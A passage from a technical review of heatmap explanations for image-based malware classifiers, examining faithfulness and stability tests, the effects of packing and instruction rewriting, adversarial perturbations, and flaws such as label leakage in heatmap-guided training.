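The deletion averages are all close to 1/17, or 0.059, the score a network would get by guessing among 17 families. Whatever the encoding, the networks must have lost nearly all their confidence soon after the first pixels were removed. This may mean that the heatmaps found the decisive pixels, but Hooker and colleagues would expect the same result if patches of average grey confused the networks wherever they appeared. Bhavikatti and Stamp did not test removing pixels in random order, which would have helped to separate the two explanations. Most of the differences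 in faithfulness come from the insertion test.

### Do accuracy and faithfulness go together?

Bhavikatti and Stamp conclude that accuracy and faithfulness do not coincide, and they warn against choosing an encoding by accuracy alone. Their own numbers mostly point the other way. Ranking the eight encodings by accuracy and by faithfulness allows a calculation of Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 18}{8 \times 63} \approx 0.79$$

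Here $d$ is the difference between an encoding's two ranks, and $n$ is the number of encodings. With eight encodings, chance produces a correlation beyond ±0.74 only about one time in 20, so the more accurate encodings tend to have the more faithful heatmaps. Bhavikatti and Stamp later retrained all eight networks, and the new accuracies give a correlation of 0.71.

The clearest exception is the byteplot, the most common encoding, which ranks fourth in accuracy but seventh in faithfulness. Bhavikatti and Stamp's main example, the polar byte-pair table, is not an exception, because it ranks second in their table of network accuracies and first in faithfulness. They write that it ranks seventh in accuracy, but that is its rank among the random forests they trained on features from the networks, so they may have mixed up the two results.

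Part of the correlation may arise because the score depends on how confident the network is to begin with. If every probability in the imaginary example were half as large, the score would fall from 0.32 to 0.16, although the heatmap would rank the pixels equally well. A more accurate network usually gives the true family a higher probability, which allows a higher score.

The paper does not give the starting probabilities, but we can estimate them roughly from another measurement. Hiding the top 20% of the pixels in one step lowered the probability by 0.448 for the polar byte-pair table and by 0.122 for the byteplot. If the networks were only guessing once 30% of the pixels were gone, they started at about 0.5 for the polar table and between 0.2 and 0.25 for the byteplot. Dividing each score by its starting probability would reduce the polar table's lead from a factor of four to a factor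 of two or less.

The same estimate suggests roughly what a random order would score. Both averages run from 10% to 100%, so the insertion average includes the complete image and the deletion average includes the empty one. This raises the score by a tenth of the difference between the probabilities for those two images, or about 0.04 for the polar table and 0.01 to 0.02 for the byteplot. The polar table's actual score of 0.229 is far higher, and the byteplot's 0.056 is a little higher.

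Like the heatmaps, the probabilities in these tests are for each file's true family, so for misclassified files the score gives no information about the family the network predicted.

### Stability under noise

The noise in the stability test had a standard deviation of 5 on a scale from 0 to 255. Bhavikatti and Stamp repeated the test five times per image and also measured what share of the top 20% of pixels stayed in the top 20%. This share ranged from 51% for the spiral to 86% for the byte-class image.

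They describe the stability ranking as nearly the inverse of the faithfulness ranking, which would force developers to trade one property for the other. But the rank correlation between faithfulness and stability is only about −0.33, and it ranges from −0.24 to −0.43 with their three other stability measures. With eight encodings, correlations this weak could easily arise by chance. Byte classes rank third in faithfulness and first in stability, and the spiral does badly on both. The apparent trade-off comes mainly from the polar byte-pair table, which is the most faithful encoding and the second least stable.

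The test may also disturb some encodings more than others. A byteplot contains pixels of all brightnesses, so noise of this size hardly shows. A byte-pair table is mostly black because most pairs are rare, so the same noise can fill thousands of empty cells. Noise in the image also doesn't correspond to a realistic change in the program. Altering some bytes in the file and redrawing the image would show more directly whether two versions of the same malware get similar heatmaps.

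High stability alone does not show that a heatmap reflects what the model uses. *Can We Trust Your Explanations?* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes in a picture. It would score very well for stability, but it does not use the network at all, so its output would stay the same if the network changed.

### Replacing what the network has learned

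*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into two tests that became standard. Both tests assume that if an explanation depends on what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed.

For the weight test, the researchers replaced the network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input, and redrew the heatmaps at each stage. For the label test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network has learned nothing useful about the images, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

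Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed both. Their maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector. Such maps seem convincing to people because they trace the outline of the object.

Grad-CAM's result depends partly on the similarity measure. In a large network trained on photographs, Grad-CAM's maps before and after randomisation had about the same score on the similarity index SSIM as those of the two methods that failed. Several malware studies also use SSIM to compare heatmaps, so a high score in those studies may be a poor guide to whether two networks rely on the same evidence.

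*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these tests depend on the images used. In a photograph with one central object, a method may mark that object whatever the network has learned. When the researchers built images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation also passed.

Malware images could have the same problem. Many byteplots have a sharp border between a dark, empty stretch and a bright one, and an untrained network might respond to it too. Recomputing the heatmaps with random weights would take little effort and would show whether a bright area near the file header comes from training. Bhavikatti and Stamp did not include this test. Passing it would not prove that a heatmap is faithful, because Grad-CAM averages gradients, which can put the highlight in the wrong place even when the heatmap depends on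 the network's weights.

### Criteria from computer security

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) proposed six criteria for judging explanation methods. They argued that security needs its own criteria because analysts have little time and attackers may try to mislead them. They left out Grad-CAM because it does not work with all types of network, but later malware studies provide some evidence about it.

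| Criterion | Meaning | Evidence for Grad-CAM on malware images |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive accuracy | The class probability falls quickly when the most relevant features are removed | It fell almost to guessing for all eight encodings, but without a random comparison |
| Sparsity | The explanation marks few features | Poor: one cell of a 7 × 7 map covers about 4,080 bytes of a 200,000-byte file |
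| Completeness | Every possible input gets a usable explanation | Bhavikatti and Stamp excluded three of their 17,000 programs because a heatmap was flat |
| Stability | Repeated runs give the same explanation | Grad-CAM uses no random sampling, so repeated runs should agree |
| Efficiency | The explanation does not delay the analyst | De Jonge explained a whole test set in 35 seconds |
| Robustness | An attacker cannot separate the explanation from the verdict | Bhavikatti and Stamp leave this to future research |

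Warnecke and colleagues use "stability" to mean consistent results across repeated runs on an unchanged file, whereas Bhavikatti and Stamp use it to mean consistent results when an image is slightly altered. A method can be stable in one sense but not the other.

Warnecke and colleagues applied six explanation methods to two Android malware detectors, a detector of malicious PDF files, and a program that finds flaws in source code. The most relevant here is DAMD, a CNN that reads the instructions of an Android app. The team replaced the instructions that each method ranked highest with one that does nothing. This is a more natural way to remove evidence than greying out pixels, because the result is still a sequence of valid instructions. After the replacements, the average probability of DAMD's original verdict was 0.499 for integrated gradients and 0.504 for layer-wise relevance propagation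 (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network and divides it among the inputs. For the other four methods, including LIME and SHAP, it was between 0.858 and 0.983, so the instructions they ranked highest had little effect on the verdict.

Sparsity matters just as much to an analyst. For one app from the GoldDream family, LRP marked 14 instructions as relevant, while LEMNA, a relative of LIME designed for security, marked 2,048. LEMNA also needed about an hour for the largest app. Warnecke and colleagues recommend integrated gradients and LRP overall. Both give a value to each input rather than to each cell of a coarse grid, so they could narrow down a region that Grad-CAM has marked.

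In all four datasets, they also found that some features unrelated to security strongly influenced the verdicts. An unfaithful explanation could hide this flaw.

Fan and colleagues then compared explanation methods on Android malware alone. Their classifiers used 295 features that researchers had selected by hand, such as permissions and system functions, rather than images. They explained the same verdicts with five methods and measured how much the lists of top features overlapped:

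$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2 \times \text{features in both lists}}{\text{length of list 1} + \text{length of list 2}}$$

The average was below 0.3 on every dataset. For one app, LIME treated the permission to read text messages as evidence of malware, while SHAP treated it as evidence against. De Jonge's results for Linux programs are similar. Grad-CAM and SHAP shared three of their ten highest-ranked sections, or 0.3 on this scale.

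The team also trained four nearly identical random forests, with 98, 99, 100 and 101 decision trees, and checked whether the explanations stayed the same. LIME and SHAP were the most consistent, with a similarity of around 0.85 in most tests, while LEMNA averaged less than 0.4. For one app, the explanation from another method, LORE, included the absence of a function for sending text messages with 99 trees and its presence with 100. A developer could check heatmaps in a similar way by training a CNN twice with different random starting weights and comparing the results, since a highlight that appears in only one network's heatmap is a poor guide to the malware.

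None of the six criteria measures whether an explanation helps the person who reads it. A heatmap could pass every faithfulness test and still leave an analyst with a seventh of a file to read, without knowing what to look for. In *SoK*, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) examined 75 studies of explainable machine learning in security and found that researchers had tested their explanations on users in only 14% of cases.

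## What happens to detectors and heatmaps when malware is disguised?

Malware authors disguise their programs so that existing detection rules no longer match them. They can pack a program or replace its instructions with others that do the same job. Packing can ruin the accuracy of an image-based detector, while simple instruction replacement barely affects it.

### Why packing changes the image and rewriting does not

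A packed program carries a short routine, called a stub, that restores the original contents in memory when the program starts. Nozomi Networks' *On the Hunt for Elusive Malware* reports that about a third of 205 IoT malware samples were packed, all with UPX, a free tool that legitimate companies also use.

If a packer halves the size of the 200,000-byte file from the earlier examples, its byteplot shrinks from 781 rows to 391 at a width of 256 pixels. The code in `.text` and the messages in `.rodata` no longer form separate areas, because the packer has compressed both into one block that looks like random noise. The header describes the new layout instead of the old one. After resizing to 224 × 224 pixels, each pixel stands for about two bytes instead of four, so even bytes that the packer left alone have a different texture and position.

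Rewriting instructions leaves the file's layout unchanged. The example file has about 140,000 bytes of code, or 35,000 four-byte MIPS instructions. Replacing one in 50 with an equivalent of the same length changes at most 2,800 bytes, or 1.4% of the file. These bytes are scattered across the code, and resizing the image blends each with unchanged neighbours.

### Packed does not mean malicious

Image-based detectors easily learn to recognise packing. In *ViPER*, Qaiser, Tahir and colleagues (2026) trained a network on byteplots of Windows programs to detect both malware and packing. The area under the ROC curve was 0.926 for malware and 0.995 for packing, so packing was much easier to detect from the images than malware. *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026) points out that malicious files in Windows training sets are packed far more often than harmless ones, which encourages a classifier to treat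 packing as a sign of malware.

In *ML-based IoT Malware Detection Under Adversarial Settings*, Abusnaina, Anwar and colleagues (2021) collected 3,000 ELF files of IoT malware from the Mirai, Gafgyt and Tsunami families and compiled 2,295 harmless programs from source code on GitHub. A CNN trained on byteplots classified every original test file correctly. After the team packed the test files with UPX, the CNN still recognised all the malware but correctly classified only 29 of the 459 harmless programs (6.3%).

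Stripping the harmless programs of debugging information and symbols (the names of functions and variables) also caused false alarms. The CNN had a perfect score on the original files, but it classified about 98% of the stripped programs as malware. It had probably learned what a freshly compiled GitHub program looks like and treated everything else as malicious.

When the team submitted the files to VirusTotal, many commercial antivirus engines made the opposite mistake and missed packed malware, though nearly all still accepted the packed harmless programs. One engine's detection rate fell from 99.5% to about 35%.

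An analyst usually doesn't need a neural network to tell that a file is packed. *An Automated and Comprehensive Framework for IoT Botnet Detection and Analysis (IoT-BDA)* (2021) describes a system that recognises packed ELF files by their high entropy. A detector could run this check first and send packed files to a sandbox.

### Packed and rewritten Windows malware

Brosolo and colleagues tested both disguises in *The Road Less Traveled*, on the 15 Windows malware families in VX-Zoo. They packed files with UPX and rewrote others with a tool that swaps individual instructions. Neither tool worked on every file. For example, all the Elkern files were already packed with UPX and could not be packed again.

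| Test files | Share of files converted | Families with no converted files | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | – | 93.4% | 87.8% |
| Rewritten | 83.3% | 2 | 93.2% | 84.7% |
| Packed | 25.2% | 4 | 39.5% | 35.7% |

Rewriting a file two or three times made no significant difference compared with rewriting it once. However, the tool made only simple changes, so the result doesn't show that the network would withstand more thorough rewriting.

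The packed files come from only 11 of the 15 families, so the scores are for different mixes of malware. If the F1 score counts the four missing families as zero, the highest possible score for packed files would be 73%. The actual score is less than half of that, so most of the drop must come from the packing. Adding packed samples to the training data recovered part of the loss.

The heatmaps hardly changed for rewritten files but changed a great deal for packed ones. For packed files, HiResCAM and SHAP gave less weight to the top of the image, where the header is, and more to the bottom. The team attributes this to UPX copying the overlay (extra data stored after a program's last section) into the packed file unchanged, which makes it the only large part that looks the same before and after packing.

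This explanation is plausible, but not every program has an overlay, and the team did not report how many of these files do. The heatmaps for ordinary files also came from the network whose training data included packed samples. If the team used the same network for the packed files, the shift shows what a network can learn to use, but may not describe the network whose score fell to 35.7%.

### Eleven ways of packing the same programs

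In *Classifying Packed Malware with Convolutional Neural Networks*, Rietveldt (2026) compared eleven packer settings on the disabled, synthetic Windows and Linux programs that de Jonge and Cardeira also studied. Rietveldt trained one ResNet-18 on unpacked files and one for each packer setting, then tested every network on every kind of file. The table gives macro-averaged F1 scores.

| Type of packing | Network trained on the same packing | Network trained on unpacked files |
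|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Only the code section compressed (two settings) | 0.998 and 1.000 | 0.71 |
| Only the code section encrypted (four settings) | 0.992 to 0.995 | 0.65 to 0.74 |
| Whole file rebuilt by UPX (three settings) | 0.947, 0.863 and 0.796 | 0.02 or less |
| Two packers that work only on Windows files | 0.997 and 1.000 | 0.10 |

The right-hand column is closer to everyday use, because a detector can encounter packers that were missing from its training data. Accuracy then depended mainly on how much of the file's layout survived. When the packer changed only the code section, the network could still use the rest of the file. When UPX rebuilt the file, accuracy was worse than random guessing among 14 classes. Brosolo and colleagues' network did better on UPX files, perhaps because VX-Zoo already contains packed malware. Kalapala and Zhang (2026), in *Packing Induced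 Bias in Deep Learning Malware Classifiers*, also studied a CNN trained on images of Windows programs, and according to Rietveldt, it did little better than chance on packers that were not in its training data.

The UPX losses in the middle column matter most for IoT devices because they all occur in Linux botnet families. Every Windows family and both harmless classes kept a perfect score. The F1 scores at the three UPX settings were 0.75, 0.37 and 0.50 for Mirai and 0.75, 0.39 and 0.19 for Gafgyt. Over all three settings, the networks classified all 247 packed Mirai files as malware but identified only 130 as Mirai, labelling 59 as Gafgyt and 58 as Tsunami.

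Rietveldt suggests two causes, the large size of these files and the features that botnets share. Compression would make the shared features a bigger problem, since it removes the messages and other small differences that separate related families. Training sets of only a few hundred files probably also contributed, although the networks for files with compressed or encrypted code sections worked with about as many.

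### When the heatmap marks compressed code

Rietveldt drew heatmaps with Score-CAM, a gradient-free relative of Grad-CAM. When the code section was compressed or encrypted, the heatmaps highlighted it almost as strongly as they did in unpacked files. To test whether the networks needed this section, Rietveldt filled it with random noise and classified the images again, then did the same with a random region of equal size as a control.

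| Region replaced by noise | Unpacked files | Encrypted code | Compressed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code section | 0.67 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Random region, same size as the code | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Data sections | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Random region, same size as the data | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

The F1 score stayed at 1.00 after noise replaced the compressed code, so the networks did not depend on the exact bytes the heatmaps marked. Replacing the data sections reduced performance more, especially when the code was encrypted. Rietveldt concludes that the networks relied more on the intact parts of the file and that a high Score-CAM value does not prove a region matters to the decision. By contrast, de Jonge found that hiding the sections marked by Grad-CAM reduced accuracy on unpacked files from the same collection.

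Rietveldt's test has a weakness. Compressed bytes already look like noise, so replacing them with other noise barely changes the image. A network that responds to the presence, length or position of a noisy block would classify the altered image the same way, and the heatmap would correctly mark that block. Filling the section with zeros would test this possibility, though the resulting image would be unlike anything in the training data.

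### Four encodings of packed files

Cardeira used the same collection to ask whether another encoding works better on packed malware, and illustrated the four encodings with a single Mirai sample. For a Mirai file of 81 kilobytes, the median size in the collection, the byteplot has about 81,000 pixels and the RGB byteplot, which stores three bytes per pixel, has about 27,000. The byte-pair table has its usual 65,536 cells. The entropy map has only about 5,000 values, because Cardeira measured entropy in a 256-byte window that moved 16 bytes at a time.

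Cardeira resized every image to 224 × 224 pixels and trained a separate ResNet-18 for each combination of encoding and packer. All four encodings reached 100% on unpacked files.

| Packing | Byteplot | RGB byteplot | Byte-pair table | Entropy map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPX | 87.2% | 85.5% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| zlib compression | 49.6% | 55.1% | 54.2% | 99.9% |
| ZIP compression | 54.3% | 54.5% | 56.2% | 99.8% |
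| MPRESS (Windows only) | 96.5% | 93.3% | 37.1% | 99.6% |

Cardeira's zlib and ZIP results contradict those of Rietveldt, who reached almost perfect scores for byteplots with both methods. Both studies used a ResNet-18 and the same number of packed files. The most likely reason for the difference is that the images were not the same. Rietveldt describes files in which only the code section is compressed, while Cardeira describes complete archives with high entropy throughout. If so, both results support the conclusion that a byteplot is useful only as long as the packer leaves part of the file's layout intact.

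The entropy map's success is surprising, because a fully compressed file has almost the same high entropy everywhere. Cardeira attributes this success to real differences between families, but file size is another possible explanation. A random forest given only each file's size classified 95.0% of the zlib files and 94.0% of the ZIP files correctly. The entropy map of a short file has few values, so resizing stretches it more than the map of a long file, and the smoothness of the enlarged picture could reveal the file's size.

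Size alone correctly classified only 52.5% of the MPRESS files, so it cannot explain the network's result on them. None of these files had a near-copy in another part of the data. The MPRESS result is therefore the study's best evidence that the network learned more than a shortcut, but it applies only to synthetic Windows programs.

Cardeira's HiResCAM heatmaps for byteplots of files packed with UPX or MPRESS were bright at the bottom, as in Brosolo and colleagues' study, but Cardeira attributes the bright area to the unpacking stub rather than to an overlay. Blacking out the bottom 32 of the 224 rows left accuracy on UPX files unchanged and lowered accuracy on MPRESS files from 100% to 85%. The network therefore did not need the region that the heatmap marked most strongly to classify UPX files. However, many of the test images had probably been in the training data, because the network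 classified 98% of the UPX images correctly before masking, compared with 87.2% in the main experiment.

The same test gave misleading results for the entropy map. Blacking out only the top row of the ZIP images reduced accuracy from 100% to 52%, and blacking out four rows reduced it to guessing. One row could hardly contain so much information. Cardeira suspected that the black rows caused the errors because a fully compressed file produces an image that is bright almost throughout. To test this for the bottom edge, Cardeira cropped ten rows from all images and trained new networks, which reached at least 99% accuracy with every packer. The drop in accuracy after masking therefore came from giving the networks unfamiliar images, a problem that also affects deletion tests.

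### A network that explains its own decision

Packing changes a file drastically. Researchers also test detectors with changes too small to see, which they calculate to cause as many errors as possible. Georgiades and colleagues did this with a self-explaining neural network, which produces an explanation as part of its calculation and needs no separate method such as Grad-CAM. From each image, their network computes eight numbers called concepts, and a weight for each concept and class. The class score is

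$$y_c = \sum_{k=1}^{8} \theta_{c,k}\, h_k$$

where $h_k$ is the value of concept $k$ and $\theta_{c,k}$ is its weight for class $c$. Both depend on the image. The explanation is the list of the eight products, which add up exactly to the score. The concepts have no names, however. Training determines what each one responds to, and an analyst would still have to work out what it means.

This network reached 99.38% accuracy on the Kaggle firmware set, which is 97.9% benign. Removing the most important concept for each image reduced its accuracy to 7.9%, while removing the least important one left it at 98.3%. The concepts that the network ranks highest therefore do affect its verdicts. Keeping only the top concept gave 98.2%, barely better than the 97.9% it would get by always answering "benign".

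The researchers then changed each pixel by at most 4 of the 255 brightness levels, using full knowledge of the network to choose the changes. They compared the result with that of an ordinary CNN with the same convolutional layers and almost the same number of weights, about 70,000.

| Images | Self-explaining network | Similarity of its explanations | Matched CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.4% | – | Not given |
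| Changed in one step | 10.4% | 0.973 | 64.8% |
| Changed in ten small steps | 3.1% | 0.957 | 46.0% |

A second ten-step method gave 3.1% and 44.4%, with a similarity of 0.953. The matched CNN made far fewer errors, so the built-in explanation did not make the network more robust, although the comparison used only one training run.

Most of these errors must be false alarms. Since 97.9% of the files are benign and the network classified only 3.1% of all files correctly, it must have mislabelled at least 96% of the benign files as malware or hackware. The fall in accuracy shows that the network is fragile, but it does not measure how much malware the network would miss.

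### Not working programs

The altered images do not correspond to programs that could run. The alterations cover the start of each file, where the ELF header is. Changing the identifying bytes there by even one level would stop Linux from loading the file, and other changes could corrupt the address where execution begins. Georgiades and colleagues therefore describe their experiment as a controlled test of robustness, not a practical attack.

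Other image tests have the same limitation. Tănăsescu (2026) found in *Robustness of CNN-based malware byteplot classification under standard image transformations* that rotating byteplots by even a small angle badly reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy. But rotating an image doesn't correspond to any natural operation on a program, and flipping it vertically would move the header to the end of the file. Such tests show which visual properties a network depends on, but the packing experiments are more realistic because they change the file itself.

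### A steady explanation can accompany a wrong verdict

The similarity in Georgiades and colleagues' results is the cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers and is 1 when they point the same way:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_k a_k b_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k a_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k b_k^2}}$$

The network's verdict can change even when the cosine similarity between its explanations stays high. Suppose two concepts contribute 3 and −2 to the "benign" score, for a total of 1, and the "malware" score is 0.5. The network answers "benign". After a small change to the image, the contributions are 2.7 and −2.4, so the benign score drops to 0.3. If the malware score is still 0.5, the network now answers "malware", although the two explanations have a cosine similarity of 0.99.

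A similarity of 0.95 to 0.97 is also hard to judge without a comparison. Nearly all the files are benign, so the explanations for two unrelated files might be almost as similar. The matched CNN's internal features before and after the changes had a similarity of 0.99, even though its accuracy fell by a third or more. The team acknowledges that high similarity is not unique to self-explaining networks.

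Georgiades and colleagues also compared several methods' heatmaps before and after the one-step change. They converted the self-explaining network's eight products into a heatmap of the image for comparison with the other methods. The SHAP and integrated gradients heatmaps changed least, the self-explaining network's were moderately stable, and Grad-CAM's were consistently the least stable. Grad-CAM's small grid may contribute, because a change in one feature map's average gradient affects the whole heatmap.

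Grad-CAM's instability is a disadvantage for an analyst who wants similar files to have similar heatmaps, but it does not prove that the heatmaps are wrong. The detector's verdict changed for about nine in ten files, and an accurate explanation might have to change with it. A stable explanation can be just as misleading if the analyst takes stability as a sign that the decision is sound.

The team suggests flagging files for which the verdict changes while the concepts stay stable. This requires two versions to compare, such as an old and a new release of the same firmware, but a detector that receives an unknown file has only the altered version. The team also warns that attackers could learn to manipulate the explanations, so the check cannot replace ordinary malware analysis. Attackers can also use heatmaps to see which regions of a file influence the detector's verdict.

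## Can heatmaps be used to improve a detector?

Researchers have tried to improve malware detectors by hiding the parts of an image that a heatmap leaves dark, by training networks on the heatmaps themselves, and by using heatmaps to choose between networks. Some detectors scored higher afterwards, but no experiment on malware has yet shown that the heatmap caused the gain. Heatmaps could also help indirectly, by showing a person what to fix, but there is even less evidence about that.

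### Hiding the parts that two CNNs ignored

Brosolo and colleagues used heatmaps from CNNs to train a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another through attention. They combined the heatmaps of two trained CNNs, both scaled from 0 to 1. A pixel stays visible if at least one heatmap has a value above 0.3 there, and every other pixel turns black. For a grid of four cells, the calculation looks like this:

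```
CNN 1        CNN 2        visible (1) or black (0)
0.9  0.2     0.4  0.1     1  0
0.1  0.2     0.2  0.7     0  1
```

The team chose the 0.3 threshold by trial and gives no accuracy figures for other thresholds. Masks made by CNNs might help another CNN merely because the networks work alike, so the team chose a transformer.

It tested two pairs of CNNs. EfficientNetB0 and DenseNet121 (E+D in the table) were the most accurate on average. EfficientNetB0 and ResNet50 (E+R) had the least similar heatmaps on two of the three datasets, so their combined masks should leave more of the image visible. The table compares the transformer's accuracy with that of the best CNN on the original images.

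| Dataset | No mask | HiResCAM, E+D | HiResCAM, E+R | Grad-CAM, E+D | Grad-CAM, E+R | Best CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big2015 | 0.907 | 0.954 | 0.939 | 0.911 | 0.921 | 0.985 |
| Malimg | 0.972 | 0.982 | 0.974 | 0.966 | 0.966 | 0.990 |
| VX-Zoo | 0.927 | 0.930 | 0.933 | 0.921 | 0.925 | 0.969 |

HiResCAM masks raised accuracy on all three Windows collections. With 30% of the files held back for testing, the gain amounts to about 150 fewer errors in 3,260 files on Big2015, but only about 28 fewer in 4,700 on VX-Zoo. All four Grad-CAM results on Malimg and VX-Zoo are below the unmasked baseline, although the paper states that every mask beat it.

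The method has little practical value in this form. It needs two CNNs to make the masks, and each CNN on its own was more accurate than the transformer that used the masks.

The experiment also lacks a control with random masks of the same size. A small transformer trained on a few thousand images can easily memorise them, and hiding any part of the images might reduce memorisation.

Another possibility is that the outline of the mask revealed the file's family, just as a mask can reveal the class in tests that delete pixels and retrain. The paper does not say whether each test file had its own mask or shared one with its family. It describes a heatmap value of 1 as "consistent use" of a pixel, which fits a family average better than a single file. If the masks came from family averages, the team needed to know a test file's family to mask it, and the transformer could recognise the family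 by the shape of the visible area.

Individual masks could leak information too. They would reflect the predictions of CNNs that correctly classified about 98% of the Big2015 files, and the transformer could learn to copy those predictions. The leak cannot be complete, because the transformer still misclassified 4.6% of the Big2015 files with the best mask, but a partial leak could explain a gain of a few points.

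Brosolo and colleagues conclude from the table that HiResCAM is better than Grad-CAM. But unless they changed the last layers of their CNNs, the two methods would have produced identical masks, and the gap between 0.954 and 0.911 on Big2015 would be due to chance differences between training runs. The paper gives only one figure for each mask, so the size of those differences is unknown.

### Random squares as a control

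Ebrahimi, Jureček and Stamp (2026), in *CAM-Guided Saliency Cutout and Image-Based Malware Classification*, included the missing control in a related experiment. Cutout is a training technique that keeps every original image and adds copies in which a square is blacked out, so that the network does not depend too much on one region. The team added four or eight copies per image, with squares covering 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the area, and placed the squares in three ways:

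- at random;
- in a region with low heatmap values, chosen from the lowest-scoring tenth of all possible positions;
- in a region with high heatmap values, chosen from the highest-scoring tenth.

The team trained a ResNet-18 on the unaltered images and used HiResCAM to compute each heatmap for the class that this network predicted, without using the true label. The team then trained a new ResNet-18 on the enlarged set and tested it on whole images. The malware images were byteplots of 1,000 files from each of 17 Windows families. The team repeated everything on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. The table gives the best of the eight settings for each method, averaged over three training runs.

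| Squares | Malware | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.83% | 62.65% |
| Random | 71.55% | 62.76% |
| Low heatmap values | 71.43% | 63.51% |
| High heatmap values | 70.66% | 60.85% |

On malware, every kind of cutout lowered accuracy. Placing the squares where the heatmap was dark instead of at random changed accuracy by between −0.56 and +0.46 points, and in six of the eight settings, whether it helped or hurt varied between training runs. The same code worked on photographs, where placing the squares in dark areas beat random placement by as much as 7.9 points when they covered 30% of the image.

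The malware heatmaps contained some information, because hiding bright regions was up to 2.0 points worse than hiding random ones. But they did not identify regions that the network did not need. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that a dark region of a byteplot may still hold structure that the classifier needs. Alternatively, the black square may fall on zero padding, where it changes nothing. They did not measure how often this happened, but they propose masks that follow program sections and avoid padding.

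These accuracies are slightly optimistic because each is the best that a network reached on its validation images during 100 rounds of training. The result also covers only one type of network, but it still weakens the case for the transformer masks. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested on whole images, so the masks could not leak information about the test files, and under that condition the heatmaps brought no gain.

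### Training on images with heatmaps drawn over them

Bhavikatti and Stamp added the heatmaps to the detector's input. They coloured each Grad-CAM heatmap, blended it into the original image at 45% strength, and trained a new MobileNetV2 on these overlays for each of their eight encodings. They compared test accuracy on the overlays and the original images twice, and the table gives the results.

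| Encoding | Original, first run | Overlay, first run | Original, second run | Overlay, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byteplot | 0.592 | 0.566 | 0.542 | 0.602 |
| Entropy map, Hilbert | 0.688 | 0.604 | 0.628 | 0.624 |
| Byte classes, Hilbert | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.348 | 0.400 |
| HIT | 0.532 | 0.532 | 0.551 | 0.548 |
| Byte pairs, square | 0.601 | 0.555 | 0.587 | 0.566 |
| Byte pairs, polar | 0.609 | 0.553 | 0.566 | 0.538 |
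| Spiral | 0.489 | 0.489 | 0.481 | 0.499 |
| Byte classes | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.537 | 0.572 |

The paper bases its conclusion on the second run, where it reports that overlays matched or beat the original images for five encodings. According to its figures, they were better for four, and the largest gain was 0.060, for the byteplot. In the first run, overlays were never better and were 2.7 points worse on average.

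When the same network design was trained twice on the same original images, its accuracy differed by 0.050 for the byteplot and by 0.085 for the Hilbert version of the byte classes. Both of these chance differences are larger than any gain from the overlays. In the first run, four encodings also have exactly the same accuracy with and without the overlay, which is very unlikely for separately trained networks, so some of these values may be copying errors.

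A better-trained network seems to help far more than an overlay. Ebrahimi and colleagues reached 72.8% with plain byteplots from the same collection, while the best overlay result on byteplots was 60.2%. The figures come from different subsets of the images, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 12 points.

### Label leakage

A more basic problem with the overlays is label leakage. Bhavikatti and Stamp computed each heatmap for the file's true family, even for test files, so the test images depended on the correct answer.

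Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, analysed this risk for explanation methods that produce a different result for each class, such as Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. They keep only the features that the explanation ranks highest and ask how well these predict the label. They prove that for some data and some methods,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(y \mid x_{\text{top}})\big] > \mathbb{E}\big[\log P(y \mid x)\big]$$

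Here $x$ is the whole input, $y$ is the true label, and $x_{\text{top}}$ is the part of the input that the explanation for $y$ ranks highest. The inequality means that this part predicts the label better than the whole input does, which is possible only because the label was used to choose the part.

Suppose a file contains equally strong evidence for two families, Mirai's at the top of the image and Gafgyt's at the bottom. A network that receives only the image can do no better than chance. The heatmap for Mirai is bright at the top, and the one for Gafgyt is bright at the bottom. If the researcher always draws the heatmap for the true family, a second network that receives the heatmap can always identify the family from the position of the bright area. It would lose this perfect accuracy in everyday use, because nobody knows the family in advance.

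The remedy is to draw the heatmap for the class the network predicts. The heatmap then depends only on the image, and Jethani and colleagues prove that such explanations cannot leak the label on average. These explanations can still mislead in individual cases by leaving out evidence against the predicted class. In one example from the paper, a patient has a 55% chance of returning to hospital, but an explanation that omits the word "denies" from "denies chest pain" makes the chance look like 80%.

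Bhavikatti and Stamp's overlays did not raise accuracy much, so they do not seem to have leaked much information about the correct family. But the results do not show how well the method would work in practice, because their first network misclassified about 40% of the byteplots, and an overlay for the predicted family would then highlight evidence for the wrong family.

### Sixteen networks and no control

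The paper's best accuracy on the 17 families is 0.777, compared with 0.751 in earlier research on the same images. To get it, Bhavikatti and Stamp trained a random forest on 4,096 numbers per file, 256 from each of 16 networks. Eight of these networks were trained on original images and eight on overlays.

The paper does not report a forest that uses only the eight networks trained on original images, so the contribution of the heatmaps is unknown. The smaller experiments have the same gap. For every encoding, adding features from the original images to features from the overlays improved the forest, for example from 0.668 to 0.707 for the byteplot, but the paper does not report whether the overlays improve a forest that already uses the original images.

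The earlier benchmark of 0.751 used no heatmaps. It came from applying XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, to a simple description of the edges in each byteplot. Bhavikatti and Stamp reached an accuracy of 0.717 on byteplots when they computed the same kind of description from the overlays and added features from a network.

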